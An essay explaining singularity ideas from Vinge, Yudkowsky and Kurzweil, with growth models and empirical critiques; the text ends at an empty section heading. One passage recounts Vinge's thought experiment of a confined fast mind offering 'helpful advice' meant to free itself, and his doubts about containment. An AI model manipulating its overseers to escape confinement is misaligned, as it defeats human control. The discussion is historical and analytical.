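# The technological singularity and the idea of a merged human–machine intelligence

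## What is meant by a technological singularity?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes further change too fast or too strange for people to predict or control. Its best-known advocates are the American mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Most versions begin with an artificial intelligence (AI) that is more intelligent than its makers. Others begin with people who connect themselves to computers, or to one another through computers, and become more intelligent together than any person alone. Writers also use the term in other ways. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings, some of which do not require greater-than-human intelligence.

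### From von Neumann to Vinge

The earliest known use of "singularity" in connection with technological progress is in an obituary of John von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician who helped to found game theory and the theory of computing. After von Neumann died in February 1957, his friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote a long memoir of him for the American Mathematical Society. In one sentence of *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Ulam did not date the conversation or make clear which of them chose the word. He did not mention thinking machines in that sentence, although he noted elsewhere in the memoir that von Neumann left a theory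 of automata unfinished.

Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, came up with the term on a scientific panel in 1982. He put it into print in January 1983, in a column for the magazine *Omni*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he describes the column as his first published attempt at the subject. In its central passage, reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, Vinge expected people soon to create intelligences greater than their own. He compared the transition that would follow to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole", because nobody could see through it. He had noticed the problem as a fiction writer, and wrote that a novelist who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the later world intelligible.

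By the time of his better-known essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge knew of Ulam's sentence. He judged that von Neumann was still thinking of normal progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Ulam described human progress becoming too fast for human life to go on as before, while in Vinge's column the inventors are no longer human. The older sense remained in use. By 1989 a character in a Marc Stiegler story in the magazine *Analog* was explaining Singularity as a time when technology changes so quickly that the effort to keep up overwhelms people, a definition that does not mention superhuman intelligence.

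### What the word means in mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is undefined or lacks a property such as smoothness. The function 1/x has one at zero, where it is undefined, and it grows past every bound as x shrinks towards zero from above. The SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* entry gives this sense, a curve that veers off towards infinity, and it is the one most people have in mind. A function can also have a singularity without going to infinity. The absolute value of x lacks only smoothness at zero, where its slope jumps from −1 to +1. Ulam's phrase "essential singularity" is also a technical term for a point where, in any neighbourhood, however small, a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. Ulam and von Neumann would both have known this meaning, but it is unclear whether Ulam intended it.

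Physicists use "singularity" for a place where a theory's quantities become infinite and its equations stop giving answers, such as the centre of a black hole. In a passage that the Long Now Foundation quotes, Stephen Hawking said that the laws of science and our ability to predict would both fail there. The event horizon is the boundary around the black hole from behind which no light returns, so an outside observer cannot see past it, but the laws of physics need not fail at the boundary. Vinge borrowed his image from the centre, but much of what he wanted to claim about prediction fits the horizon better, because the world after a technological singularity might be orderly and merely hidden from people living before it.

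Vinge (2005) explained the name in slides for a conference talk. It draws on the mathematical sense of a singularity as a loss of some regularity, "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite", and on the physical sense of a place where the rules change and what lies beyond is harder to know. Critics sometimes dismiss the hypothesis as unphysical because nothing real becomes infinite, but Vinge's usage does not require anything to become infinite. Sandberg blames the word for the misunderstanding, and found few writers, if any, who think that progress could literally become infinite.

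### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Some of the models behind the hypothesis do contain infinities, so it helps to distinguish two kinds of curve from the start.

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every 10 years reaches 4 after 20 years, 1,024 after 100 years and about a million after 200 years. It never becomes infinite, and the curve has no special moment at which it takes off. The quantity grows by a factor of 32 every 50 years, and the "knee" that people see on a graph moves when someone changes the scale of the axes.

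In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks fast enough that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Suppose the first doubling takes 10 years, the second 5, the third 2.5, and so on. These times add up to 20 years, so the quantity passes every finite value before year 20. After *t* years, it is 20/(20 − *t*) times its starting value.

| Years elapsed | Doubling every 10 years | Doublings of 10, 5, 2.5 … years |
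|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 17.5 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 19 | 3.7 | 20 |
| 20 | 4 | infinite |

With imperfect data, the two columns would be hard to tell apart for the first ten years. A quantity can keep doubling faster and still be finite at every date. For example, if its doublings take 10, 5, 3⅓, 2½ years and so on (10 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4), the total time they take grows without limit.

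One equation that Sandberg reviews covers both kinds of growth. Let *X* be the stock of knowledge and *X*′ the speed at which it grows:

*X*′ = *gX*^φ

Here *g* is a constant, and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge speeds up the discovery of more. If φ = 1, growth is exponential. If φ is above 1, the growing quantity becomes infinite at a finite date (the right-hand column of the table shows φ = 2), and if φ is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. Even small departures from 1 matter. At φ = 1.1, each doubling takes about 93% as long as the one before, so a quantity that first doubles in 10 years becomes infinite after about 149 years.

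Some economists rule out values above 1 from the start, arguing that nobody can acquire infinite knowledge in a finite time. Sandberg thinks this is too hasty, and he seems to be right. A hyperbolic curve can describe a process well for a long time and then fail because of some factor outside the model. World population, for example, grew roughly hyperbolically until it departed from the curve in the 1970s. The old pattern has to break by the date at which such a curve goes to infinity, but we can't infer from that date what comes next.

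### Three claims that share the name

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that people were conflating separate ideas. He sorted the discussion into three schools, which largely match Sandberg's main groupings.

He called the first school Accelerating Change. Its members hold that technology supplies the means for further technology, so change speeds up, and people who expect the next fifty years to resemble the last fifty will underestimate how much changes. Kurzweil is its chief advocate. Vinge's Event Horizon school holds that human brains have produced all technical progress so far, and that once technology produces something smarter than a human brain, the future will differ in kind from the past. The Intelligence Explosion school goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described a runaway process in which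 machines design better machines. If intelligence is the source of technology, and technology can raise intelligence, each gain in intelligence helps produce the next.

These modest claims support one another, but Yudkowsky argued that each school also has a bold form and that the bold forms conflict. The bold version of accelerating change holds that progress follows curves smooth enough to predict the date of a given invention. The bold event horizon claim is that the future after superhuman intelligence is wholly unpredictable, because knowing where the chess computer Deep Blue will move would require playing as well as Deep Blue. In the bold version of the intelligence explosion, each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, until progress runs at the speed of transistors. A forecaster who describes the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the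 regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI therefore contradicts both of the other schools.

The chess example does not establish the bold version of the event horizon claim. A person who cannot guess Deep Blue's next move can still predict that it would beat them. Likewise, anyone who knew what a superhuman mind was trying to achieve could predict something about the outcome, though little about how the mind would bring it about.

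Even among the modest claims, some can be true while others are false. If computing power doubled every two years for the rest of the century but no machine ever matched a human engineer, each decade would bring more change than the one before, yet no superhuman machine would appear. The trend would also be easy to extrapolate, because steady doubling forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

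An event horizon could arise without accelerating progress. Sandberg describes a model, based on a sketch by Yudkowsky, in which human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year. The machines start far below human level, where people are poor at noticing differences, so they seem not to improve. They then pass through the narrow human range and keep improving. Observers report a sudden leap, although the rate never changed and no machine helped to build another. People would still share the world with minds whose actions they could not predict.

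Feedback can also operate without the rest. Suppose that each generation of machines designs a more intelligent successor, but the problems get harder and each step takes twice as long as the last, so that the steps take one, two, four and then eight years. The loop works as Good described, but progress keeps slowing on a predictable schedule. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) makes a related distinction between a rise in intelligence and a rise in speed. If machines that match human engineers double their own speed with every two years' worth of work, the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third takes six months. The series ends within four years, even if the machines become no more intelligent. Chalmers uses the word "singularity" only for Good's mechanism, with or without the gain in speed.

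It is unclear how long the transition would last. Vinge's 2005 slides describe two possibilities, a soft takeoff and a hard takeoff. A soft takeoff would take years, and people might dispute when it began and ended. A hard takeoff might be over in less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning.

### A machine apart from us, or a union with us

A superintelligence is an intelligence that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. A program that beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else does not qualify. Chalmers requires a superintelligence to be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He distinguishes this from an AI that merely surpasses the most intelligent human. Extra speed alone does not count in his scheme, and because he measures intelligence by behaviour, a superintelligence need not be conscious. The definition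 assumes that intelligence is a single thing that can be compared across people, mice and machines. Chalmers grants that someone might deny this assumption, but adopts it as a simplification.

Chalmers has artificial systems in mind, but the general definition does not restrict what a superintelligence can consist of. The other tradition starts from cybernetics, the study of control, communication and feedback in animals, machines and societies. The mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in 1948, from the Greek for "steersman". A thermostat is the usual simple example. It measures a room's temperature, compares it with a target and switches the heating on or off, which changes the next measurement. A steersman does the same with a compass and a rudder. To a cyberneticist, the steersman, compass, rudder and ship form one system, and it makes little difference that only the steersman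 is alive.

A singularity might also be a change in how people and machines are organised. Yudkowsky's three schools do not include this meaning, but Sandberg's longer list does, as a phase transition to a new form of organisation. He names the Soviet-born cyberneticist Valentin Turchin among its proponents. The idea is modelled on biology, where single cells combined into bodies, then specialised and came to depend on the whole. In the same way, some or all of humanity might become a superorganism, an organism-like whole whose parts are themselves organisms. A recent version is the "Syntellect", the single self-aware mind that the writer Alex Vikoulov expects connected people and machines to become.

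Superhuman intelligence might be a machine separate from us or a union of people and machines. Vinge's 1993 essay contrasts AI with what he called intelligence amplification, the enhancement of people by interfaces and networks. The introduction to a volume of essays on the Eden Study website also separates artificial superintelligence from the enhancement of human beings, and treats the second as a radically different scenario. Some cases are hard to classify, such as uploading, the hypothetical transfer of a mind from a brain to a computer, which would produce an intelligence that began as human but ran on a machine. A workable test is whether people take part in the superhuman thinking or only live with its results.

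All three of Yudkowsky's claims can apply whether the superior intelligence is separate from people or includes them. He remarked that people with brain–computer interfaces, devices that connect the nervous system to a machine, would probably use their added intelligence to design better interfaces. This difference affects the event horizon claim most, because the argument for it depends on people being outside a mind cleverer than their own. People who were part of that mind might understand some of what it was doing. But they might understand very little, just as a neuron takes part in a person's thinking without understanding any of it.

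## What did Vernor Vinge argue in 1993?

In March 1993, at a symposium of NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute, Vinge claimed that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He then asked whether anyone could prevent this and, if not, how people might guide events so as to survive.

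### Four routes to superhuman intelligence

Vinge listed four ways in which it might happen:

- Computers become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, wake up as one superhuman entity.
- The interfaces between people and computers become so intimate that it is reasonable to call the users superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

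The first route involves only machines, the second and third join people to machines, and the fourth changes people without using machines. Vinge noticed that people who talk about creating superhuman intelligence usually mean an AI project, and he wanted them to take the other routes just as seriously.

He also thought that having several routes made the event more likely. This is true only if the routes can fail separately, and he acknowledged that the first three all depend heavily on better computer hardware. His forecast of a date between 2005 and 2030 also relied mainly on steady hardware improvement. If that improvement had stopped, it would have threatened three of the four routes at once. In a later list, which Gizmodo reprinted, he added a fifth route that also depends on hardware. In this route, called Digital Gaia, the network of microprocessors embedded in the world around us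 becomes effective enough to count as a superhuman being.

### The analogy with natural selection

Vinge expected change to be very fast after that, mainly because of an analogy with evolution. Animals can adapt to a problem, but often no faster than natural selection allows. If a new poison appears in their food, the species adapts because the vulnerable animals die and the resistant ones breed. People can simulate the results of their ideas in their heads and try only the promising ones, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that run such simulations much faster than a brain would bring a similar jump in speed. If they also set off Good's runaway, further jumps might follow at shorter intervals. He thought the first of these jumps might surprise even the researchers responsible, who would believe they were only adjusting some parameters.

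In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's ideas for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied. The discussion continued for two weeks in September on the Extropians email list, a forum for people who hoped to extend human abilities through technology. There, Hanson took Vinge to mean that progress speeds up when processors speed up (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). He objected that progress accelerated greatly over the hundred thousand years before the twentieth century, although human brains got no faster, and that growth did not increase much during the twentieth century even as computers became enormously faster.

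Hal Finney, another member of the list, replied that computers might matter only above some threshold, and that the world's computers still amounted to very little compared with its brains. That would explain Hanson's second problem, but not where the threshold is. The analogy is a reason to expect faster change after superhuman intelligence arrives, but we can't use it to determine whether "faster" means days or decades. Vinge admitted in the essay that he had only analogies to offer for the period just after the event.

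### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge described two kinds of superhuman mind in the essay. *Weak superhumanity* is a mind like a person's that runs faster. *Strong superhumanity* is a different and more capable kind of mind, though he found it hard to say precisely what it would be like.

Speed alone would make a large difference. A mind that ran a million times faster than ours would experience a year in about 32 seconds and more than 57,000 years in three weeks. Vinge guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of our time.

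Vinge illustrated the limits of speed by asking readers to imagine a dog's mind running very fast. At a million times the normal rate, a thousand years of a dog's life would take about nine hours, but he doubted that they would add up to any human insight. The dog would only have more time to think the thoughts that dogs have. He allowed that the result might differ if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first, but the difference would then come from the rewiring, with speed only helping.

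The dog example explains the difference between weak and strong superhumanity, but it isn't evidence that the strong kind is possible. We know that there are better kinds of mind than a dog's because we have one, but nobody has yet met a mind that is to ours as ours is to a dog's. Vinge's argument depended on the strong kind because he believed it would shape the world after the singularity, while most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind. He told Finney and colleagues that uploading, in its most conservative form, yields only weak superhumanity, because the uploaded people would think faster without becoming much greater in themselves.

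### Why he thought nobody could prevent or contain it

Vinge wrote that if the singularity can happen, it will. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so forbidding one only ensures that somebody else gets it first. He thought the work would continue even if every government in the world understood the threat and was terrified of it.

This is a good argument against a ban by one country, but a much weaker one against a ban that all the major powers agree to and can verify, because a country that keeps to such an agreement does not give a rival the advantage. Vinge did not examine that case. He treated competitiveness as a fixed fact about people and concluded that they could influence only the starting conditions, as a small push can set off an avalanche, and that it might not be clear which push was the right one.

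The nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler had also predicted superhuman machines, and proposed confining them so that people could inspect their results and use them safely. Vinge argued against this with a thought experiment in which you are locked in your house, with a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. Over some years of your own time, you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also happen to set you free. The masters could avoid this danger by ignoring everything you told them, but then they would gain nothing by keeping you. The argument requires only weak superhumanity, meaning a mind like a human's but faster.

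The alternative was to build rules into the machine, like Isaac Asimov's laws for his fictional robots. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would leave the machine clearly less capable than one without them, and that competition would then favour the dangerous machine. This objection depends on his earlier claim about competition and on the assumption that safe rules always make a machine much less capable, for which he gave no evidence. A rule that made a machine only slightly less useful might well survive in the market, particularly if customers were afraid of machines without it.

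Vinge thought human extinction was possible if the singularity went badly, but that it might not be the most frightening outcome. A strongly superhuman mind would probably consist of many parts, some as intelligent as a person, and it might use those person-level minds only to process signals. He looked for guidance to a rule he remembered as I. J. Good's, that we should treat our inferiors as we would like our superiors to treat us. Vinge liked the rule but found it hard to explain what a superior being would gain by following it.

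### The case for intelligence amplification

Vinge thought that intelligence amplification (IA) was very likely a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI alone. An AI researcher has to work out what human intelligence is and then build a machine that has all of it, but an IA researcher can add to a human mind, in which the hardest of those problems are already solved. He believed that a person with a PhD and a good computer workstation could probably already get the highest possible score on any written intelligence test. As precedents from biology, he cited A. G. Cairns-Smith's speculation that life began as an adjunct to a more primitive, crystalline form of life, and Lynn Margulis's argument that mutualism, cooperation from which both partners benefit, is the great driving force of evolution.

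Vinge wanted people to see that work on networks and interfaces could be as profound as AI research, though he did not want less money for AI research. He also suggested a list of projects.

Several of Vinge's proposals paired one person with one machine. Tournament organisers could let human–computer teams play chess, since programs could already beat almost everyone and few people had asked what a human player could achieve with such a program. Programmers could design displays that let human intuition guide work normally left to machines, such as hill-climbing, the search for the highest point on a surface that may have many dimensions. Artists could combine their abilities with those of computers, rather than using computers only to save labour. Systems that advise people on decisions could also take guidance from them.

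Other projects on the list linked groups of people through computers. Software for office networks might make a team more effective than its individual members, and Vinge suggested treating such a team as a "combination organism" that needed its own rules of order. The largest project was to use the internet as a joint tool of people and machines. He thought it was progressing faster than anything else on the list and might bring about the singularity first. His example was Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups. He believed that computer systems would have collapsed under their own complexity without the help that Usenet's "group mind" gave to the people who ran them.

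Vinge's last group of projects involved direct connections to the body. These included artificial limbs, brain links carrying 100 bits per second for stroke patients, and links through the optic nerve carrying perhaps a million bits per second. His most radical idea was to give developing animal embryos access to simulated neural structures, so that the brain and the connection would grow together.

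Vinge's case that amplifying human intelligence is the easier route is convincing for the first steps but less so for the last. A chess player with a program, or an engineer with a better display, does more of what people already do, and Vinge's example of the dog suggests that this may never produce a different kind of mind. The embryo experiments come closest to rewiring the dog's mind, but they are also the hardest items on his list. The group projects fall in between, because a team can have abilities that none of its members has.

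By September 1998, Vinge was more cautious about intelligence amplification (IA). He told Finney and colleagues that it might develop slowly and then take off explosively. He also ranked the possibilities, though he called it foolish to bet on them. He put a very hard takeoff from finely distributed computer systems first. He ranked second the possibility that no singularity happens because people never learn to manage complex software. IA tied for third with a scenario in which human society and its networks become the superhuman being, which he expected to be gentle. He had hoped that IA would be a clearly safer route, but had already concluded in the 1993 essay that he could not promise that.

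### What happens to the self

People might welcome IA because they would take part in the superhuman intelligence themselves, but Vinge gave a reason to doubt that they would remain the same people. People now exchange far less information through speech and writing than moves around inside each head. He expected strongly superhuman beings to communicate at many different rates, some far higher than speech allows. They could then copy and merge pieces of ego, and a self-awareness could grow or shrink to suit the problem at hand.

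Vinge argued that the usual notions of good and evil depend on isolated, unchanging minds with low-bandwidth connections between them, and that the era after the singularity would not fit those notions. Suppose, for example, that two engineers merge for an afternoon to solve a problem and then separate. Each remembers having the decisive idea. If the merged engineer made a promise, it is unclear which of the two has to keep it, or whether either of them made it. Our ideas about credit and blame assume that one person stays one person. Vinge thought that a new ethics might use the bandwidth of a connection to decide where one self stops and another begins.

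Vinge reached a similar conclusion by considering immortality. After a few thousand years, a mind would resemble a repeating tape more than a person unless it grew. If it kept growing, it would eventually look back on its original self and might feel little in common with it, even though it contained everything that person had been and vastly more. So even in the best case, where humans became their own successors, Vinge expected the result to be deeply strange to the people who began the process.

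All of this depends on being able to copy and merge parts of a mind, which Vinge assumed without argument. The fact that digital files can be copied and combined does not show that memories or intentions can be. This is less of a problem for AI systems and uploaded minds, which would already be software, than for people whose brains are connected to computers.

### If no singularity comes

In the essay, Vinge also described how he might be wrong. The philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose had argued against the possibility of thinking machines, and if they were right, the first route was impossible. It was also uncertain how much computing power was needed to match the brain. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants accepted an estimate that computers would reach that level in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor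 of a thousand of it. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, in which case existing machines might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion.

In that last case, or if Searle or Penrose was right, Vinge expected hardware improvements to level off in the early 2000s. New generations of chips would become too complex for people to design, and they would not be able to automate the work. The world would have very powerful computers, but nothing would ever "wake up". People would probably regard the period as a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress.

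By 1998 he considered software the likelier obstacle. In his replies to the commentators, Vinge proposed "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", according to which the greatest possible effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware:

*E* = *k* log *H*

Here *H* is the effectiveness of the hardware, *E* is the best that software can do with it, and *k* is a constant. If *H* doubles every two years, *E* rises by the same fixed amount every two years, so exponential progress in hardware produces only steady progress in what computers can do. Ten doublings make the hardware about a thousand times better and twenty make it about a million times better, but the second ten add no more to *E* than the first. Vinge did not claim that this law was true, and pointed out that he had not defined the effectiveness of software. He suggested watching how people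 built large systems. If they continued to use conventional, deterministic engineering, he would bet on the Counterpoint, whereas a shift to unpredictable, more biological methods would point to a singularity.

Vinge (2007) devoted a talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, to this case, though he still regarded the singularity as the most likely outcome apart from a catastrophe. His alternative scenario begins with an "Age of Failed Dreams," in which ever larger software projects fail, some so badly that their owners have to abandon them. Customers then have no use for faster chips, so manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law ends even though no physical limit prevents faster chips. Research that needs better computers stagnates, and nobody builds a strong AI.

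Vinge described three futures that might follow. In "A Return to MADness", named after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction, environmental stress pushes nations back into a nuclear confrontation that ends in war. In "The Golden Age", population settles at around three billion and people become steadily better educated and wiser. In "The Wheel of Time", civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. He thought the last was the most probable. He advised building self-sufficient settlements away from Earth, which would first require much cheaper launches, and studying how to keep old people youthful, because people who expect to live for centuries have a reason to plan that far ahead.

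### Can anyone know what comes afterwards?

Vinge had written of an "opaque wall" across the future, and he said the 1998 commentators attacked this idea most often. In earlier conversations, people had mostly doubted that anyone could build a machine equal to a human mind.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom objected that unknowability is a very strong claim, because it means that nobody knows, or even could know, what the world will be like after the singularity. If so, nobody would have a reason to try for a good singularity instead of a bad one, since no present action would have foreseeable results. Vinge's own essay is open to this objection, because he urged people to choose the starting conditions carefully. Bostrom also thought that a superintelligence would keep the values its makers gave it, unless they made a serious mistake, so people might know its goals in advance.

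Hanson rejected Vinge's comparison of people facing a superhuman mind to goldfish facing people. He argued that goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, whereas people have general language and a developed science of minds, and so should be able to understand a greater mind at least in outline. Finney argued that even simpler animals can predict us to some extent. Butterflies avoid large creatures, including people, and fleas and cockroaches have long prospered around us. An insect's behaviour embodies a crude model of the world that predicts us well enough for the insect's purposes, so we might predict some of what a superhuman mind does without understanding its thoughts.

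Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he increasingly found a more moderate view plausible. On this view, the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person. It would make decisions using the results of enormous amounts of work done outside its awareness, and would resemble a human with extraordinarily good intuition. Vinge reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence looked achievable if technical progress continued for some years, and that the progress that followed would be qualitatively harder to understand than past progress. Hanson accepted that he could hardly object to that wording and moved on to the question of speed. When Vinge declined to restrict the discussion to one scenario, Hanson gave up, complaining that "singularity" now seemed to mean only that superhumans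 would bring big changes.

The complaint is fair, because the milder claim is much easier to accept and rules out very little. The stronger claim doesn't fit Vinge's own writing, since he described the structure of superhuman minds, how they would communicate and what they might do with lesser minds. Yet he returned to the stronger claim in 2007, telling his audience that events after the singularity are as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm.

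Michael Lorrey, another member of the list, also objected, but on the grounds that people who become more intelligent can see further ahead, so for them the singularity would always recede, like a horizon. In his answer to Finney and colleagues, Vinge agreed that it might look that way to someone who became greater than human. He still preferred the word "singularity", because a traveller who watches a horizon recede remains the same traveller, and he doubted that people who went through the change would remain the same. He compared them to a four-cell embryo that becomes a child. The child includes everything the embryo was, but Vinge did not think it made sense to describe the child as an embryo that had moved on to better things.

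## What is Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, and does the record support it?

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is the claim that evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up exponentially because each stage supplies tools for the next. Vinge reasoned about what would follow once something more intelligent than people existed, whereas Kurzweil starts from a trend that he traces back to the first cells. He treats the singularity as the part of the curve where unaided people can no longer keep up. He also uses the trend to predict dates, and in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he put the singularity in 2045.

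### The law and the six epochs

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, described two feedback loops. In the first, each stage of evolution produces methods that help create the next, as when engineers use computers to design faster computers. In the second, people put more money and effort into a process as it becomes more effective, so the rate of growth itself increases. He thought the first loop also operated in biological evolution, long before human technology. By his account, primitive cells took billions of years to evolve, the new body plans of the Cambrian explosion took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* took only hundreds of thousands. The first tools then took tens of thousands of years, but by the year 1000 a fundamental change of method took only a century or two.

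Kurzweil estimated that the rate of technical progress doubles about every ten years. On that assumption alone, the twenty-first century would bring nearly 15,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. His figure is 20,000, because he thinks the acceleration is also accelerating. Both figures depend on a unit of progress that he does not define. Researchers can measure how many calculations per second a dollar buys, but there is no agreed way to check his statement that the whole twentieth century amounted to about 25 years of progress at the 2000 rate.

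In the 2005 book, he divided history into six epochs according to where information is stored and processed. In the first epoch it is in the structure of atoms and molecules, in the second in DNA, in the third in the patterns of nervous systems, and in the fourth in the designs of human technology. In the fifth epoch, which begins with the singularity, technology merges with human intelligence. In the sixth, intelligence spreads from Earth until it saturates the matter and energy of the universe.

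### How he expects people to merge with AI

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil expected the next great change to be from biological thinking to a hybrid of biological and nonbiological thinking. He held that the resulting intelligence would still represent human civilisation. The merger would depend on nanobots, robots no larger than a blood cell. He thought they would be workable by 2030, and that billions of them could travel through the capillaries of a living brain and scan it from inside. In the 2005 book, they would also exchange signals with neurons to create virtual reality from within the nervous system and extend a person's thinking.

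*The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) describes a more specific arrangement, which Kurzweil began to set out in *How to Create a Mind* (2012). He regards the neocortex, the outer layer of a mammal's brain, as a hierarchy of pattern recognisers. The lower levels respond to simple features such as the edge of a shape, and the upper levels to abstract ones such as irony. In the 2030s, he expects nanobots to connect the upper levels wirelessly to artificial neocortex running on computers in distant data centres (the cloud). A person with a difficult problem would draw on extra levels there, much as a phone sends a search to a server, but would experience the result as their own thought. Kurzweil compares this to the growth of the neocortex in our ancestors. The size of the skull eventually limited that growth, but it would not limit an artificial neocortex in the cloud.

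The biological share of a merged human–machine mind would soon be small. If the artificial part started with a thousandth of the brain's capacity and doubled every year while the brain stayed the same, it would overtake the brain after ten years and have about a thousand times its capacity after twenty.

Kurzweil kept both dates in the second book, 2045 and his earlier forecast of 2029 for human-level AI, but the route to intelligent software changed. In 2001 he considered copying the design of the brain the most compelling route. By 2024, large neural networks trained on human writing had achieved much of this without a detailed map of the brain, and he credited the growth in computing power that made their training possible. The merger therefore still requires nanobots, although AI no longer does. We cannot tell from his computing curves when nanobots will arrive, because cheaper calculation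 does not by itself make it safe to put billions of machines into someone's bloodstream.

### The model behind the curve

Kurzweil supported the law with a small mathematical model. Let *V* be the power of computers, in calculations per second per unit of cost, and let *W* be the world's knowledge of how to build them. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power:

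*V* = *c*₁*W*

d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*V*

If we put the first equation into the second, we get d*W*/d*t* = *c*₁*c*₂*W*. Knowledge then grows at a constant percentage rate:

*W* = *W*₀e^(*c*₁*c*₂*t*)

This is ordinary exponential growth. The second feedback loop enters through *N*, the resources that people devote to computing, which Kurzweil assumes grow exponentially themselves, as *N* = *c*₃e^(*c*₄*t*). Knowledge now grows in proportion to *N* times *V*:

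d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*NV* = *c*₁*c*₂*c*₃e^(*c*₄*t*)*W*

The percentage growth rate of *W* is no longer constant, because it rises in step with spending. With *W*₀ as the starting value, the solution is:

*W* = *W*₀ exp[(*c*₁*c*₂*c*₃/*c*₄)(e^(*c*₄*t*) − 1)]

This is a double exponential, an exponential inside the exponent of another. The final formula in the 2001 essay is mistaken because it multiplies two exponents that each contain time. The result grows as a constant to the power *t*², so its growth rate rises linearly, not exponentially. The 2005 book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, gives a true double exponential.

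Like the simple exponential, the double exponential is finite at every date, because e^(*c*₄*t*) is always finite. Kurzweil writes that growth rates remain finite, though extraordinarily large. His singularity depends on how fast people can follow events, so he expects it to look less abrupt to people who have merged with their technology.

But the result depends on the first equation. Kurzweil calls it conservative because he believes that independent innovations multiply each other's effects. If each new piece of knowledge raised computing power by a fixed factor, *V* would grow exponentially with *W*, and the appendix shows that knowledge would then become infinite at a finite date, as it does in Sandberg's equation when φ is above 1. Kurzweil rejects both versions because matter and energy are apparently finite and because he thinks a double exponential matches the data. *Simple Equations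 for Vinge's Technological Singularity* gives better reasons to doubt that innovations simply multiply: new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and searching through more knowledge may take more computation.

To fit the model to history, Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. Their speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. His formula for the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys is:

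*S* = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

On this curve the doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000 and eight months in 2049, as the growth rate rises by a factor of 3.4 per century. In the model, the growth rate is proportional to *N*, the resources for computing, so these should also have risen by a factor of 3.4 during the twentieth century. By the appendix's estimate, they rose from almost nothing to about a trillion dollars a year. The double exponential may describe the 49 machines well, but the model does not explain it.

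### The rising cost of Moore's law

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2020) found a similar gap in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They compared Moore's law with the research effort behind it, which they measured as research spending divided by the wage of a skilled researcher. The doubling time stayed near two years from the early 1970s to 2014, while research effort rose 18-fold. If research effort replaces *N* in Kurzweil's model, the doubling time should have fallen from two years to about 40 days.

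Rising effort is part of Kurzweil's law, so these figures do not refute his claim that exponential growth can continue, but they do change the explanation for that growth. Over those four decades the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-millionfold, while the percentage growth produced by each unit of research fell to one eighteenth of its starting level. This corresponds to a φ of about 0.8 in Sandberg's equation, so with a constant number of researchers each doubling would have taken longer than the last. Moore's law kept its pace because companies kept hiring researchers, and they can't expand the research workforce faster than the population forever unless machines do some of the research.

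In *Trends in GPU Price-Performance*, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu (2022) studied 470 graphics processors, the type of chip on which most AI runs, released between 2006 and 2021. The processors' speed per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years, a 64-fold improvement over 15 years. For the same period, Kurzweil's formula gives a doubling time of about one year and a more than 20,000-fold improvement. Processors with special circuits for AI have done better than the general figure, but the price trend is much closer to an ordinary exponential than to one whose rate keeps rising.

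### S-curves and the complexity brake

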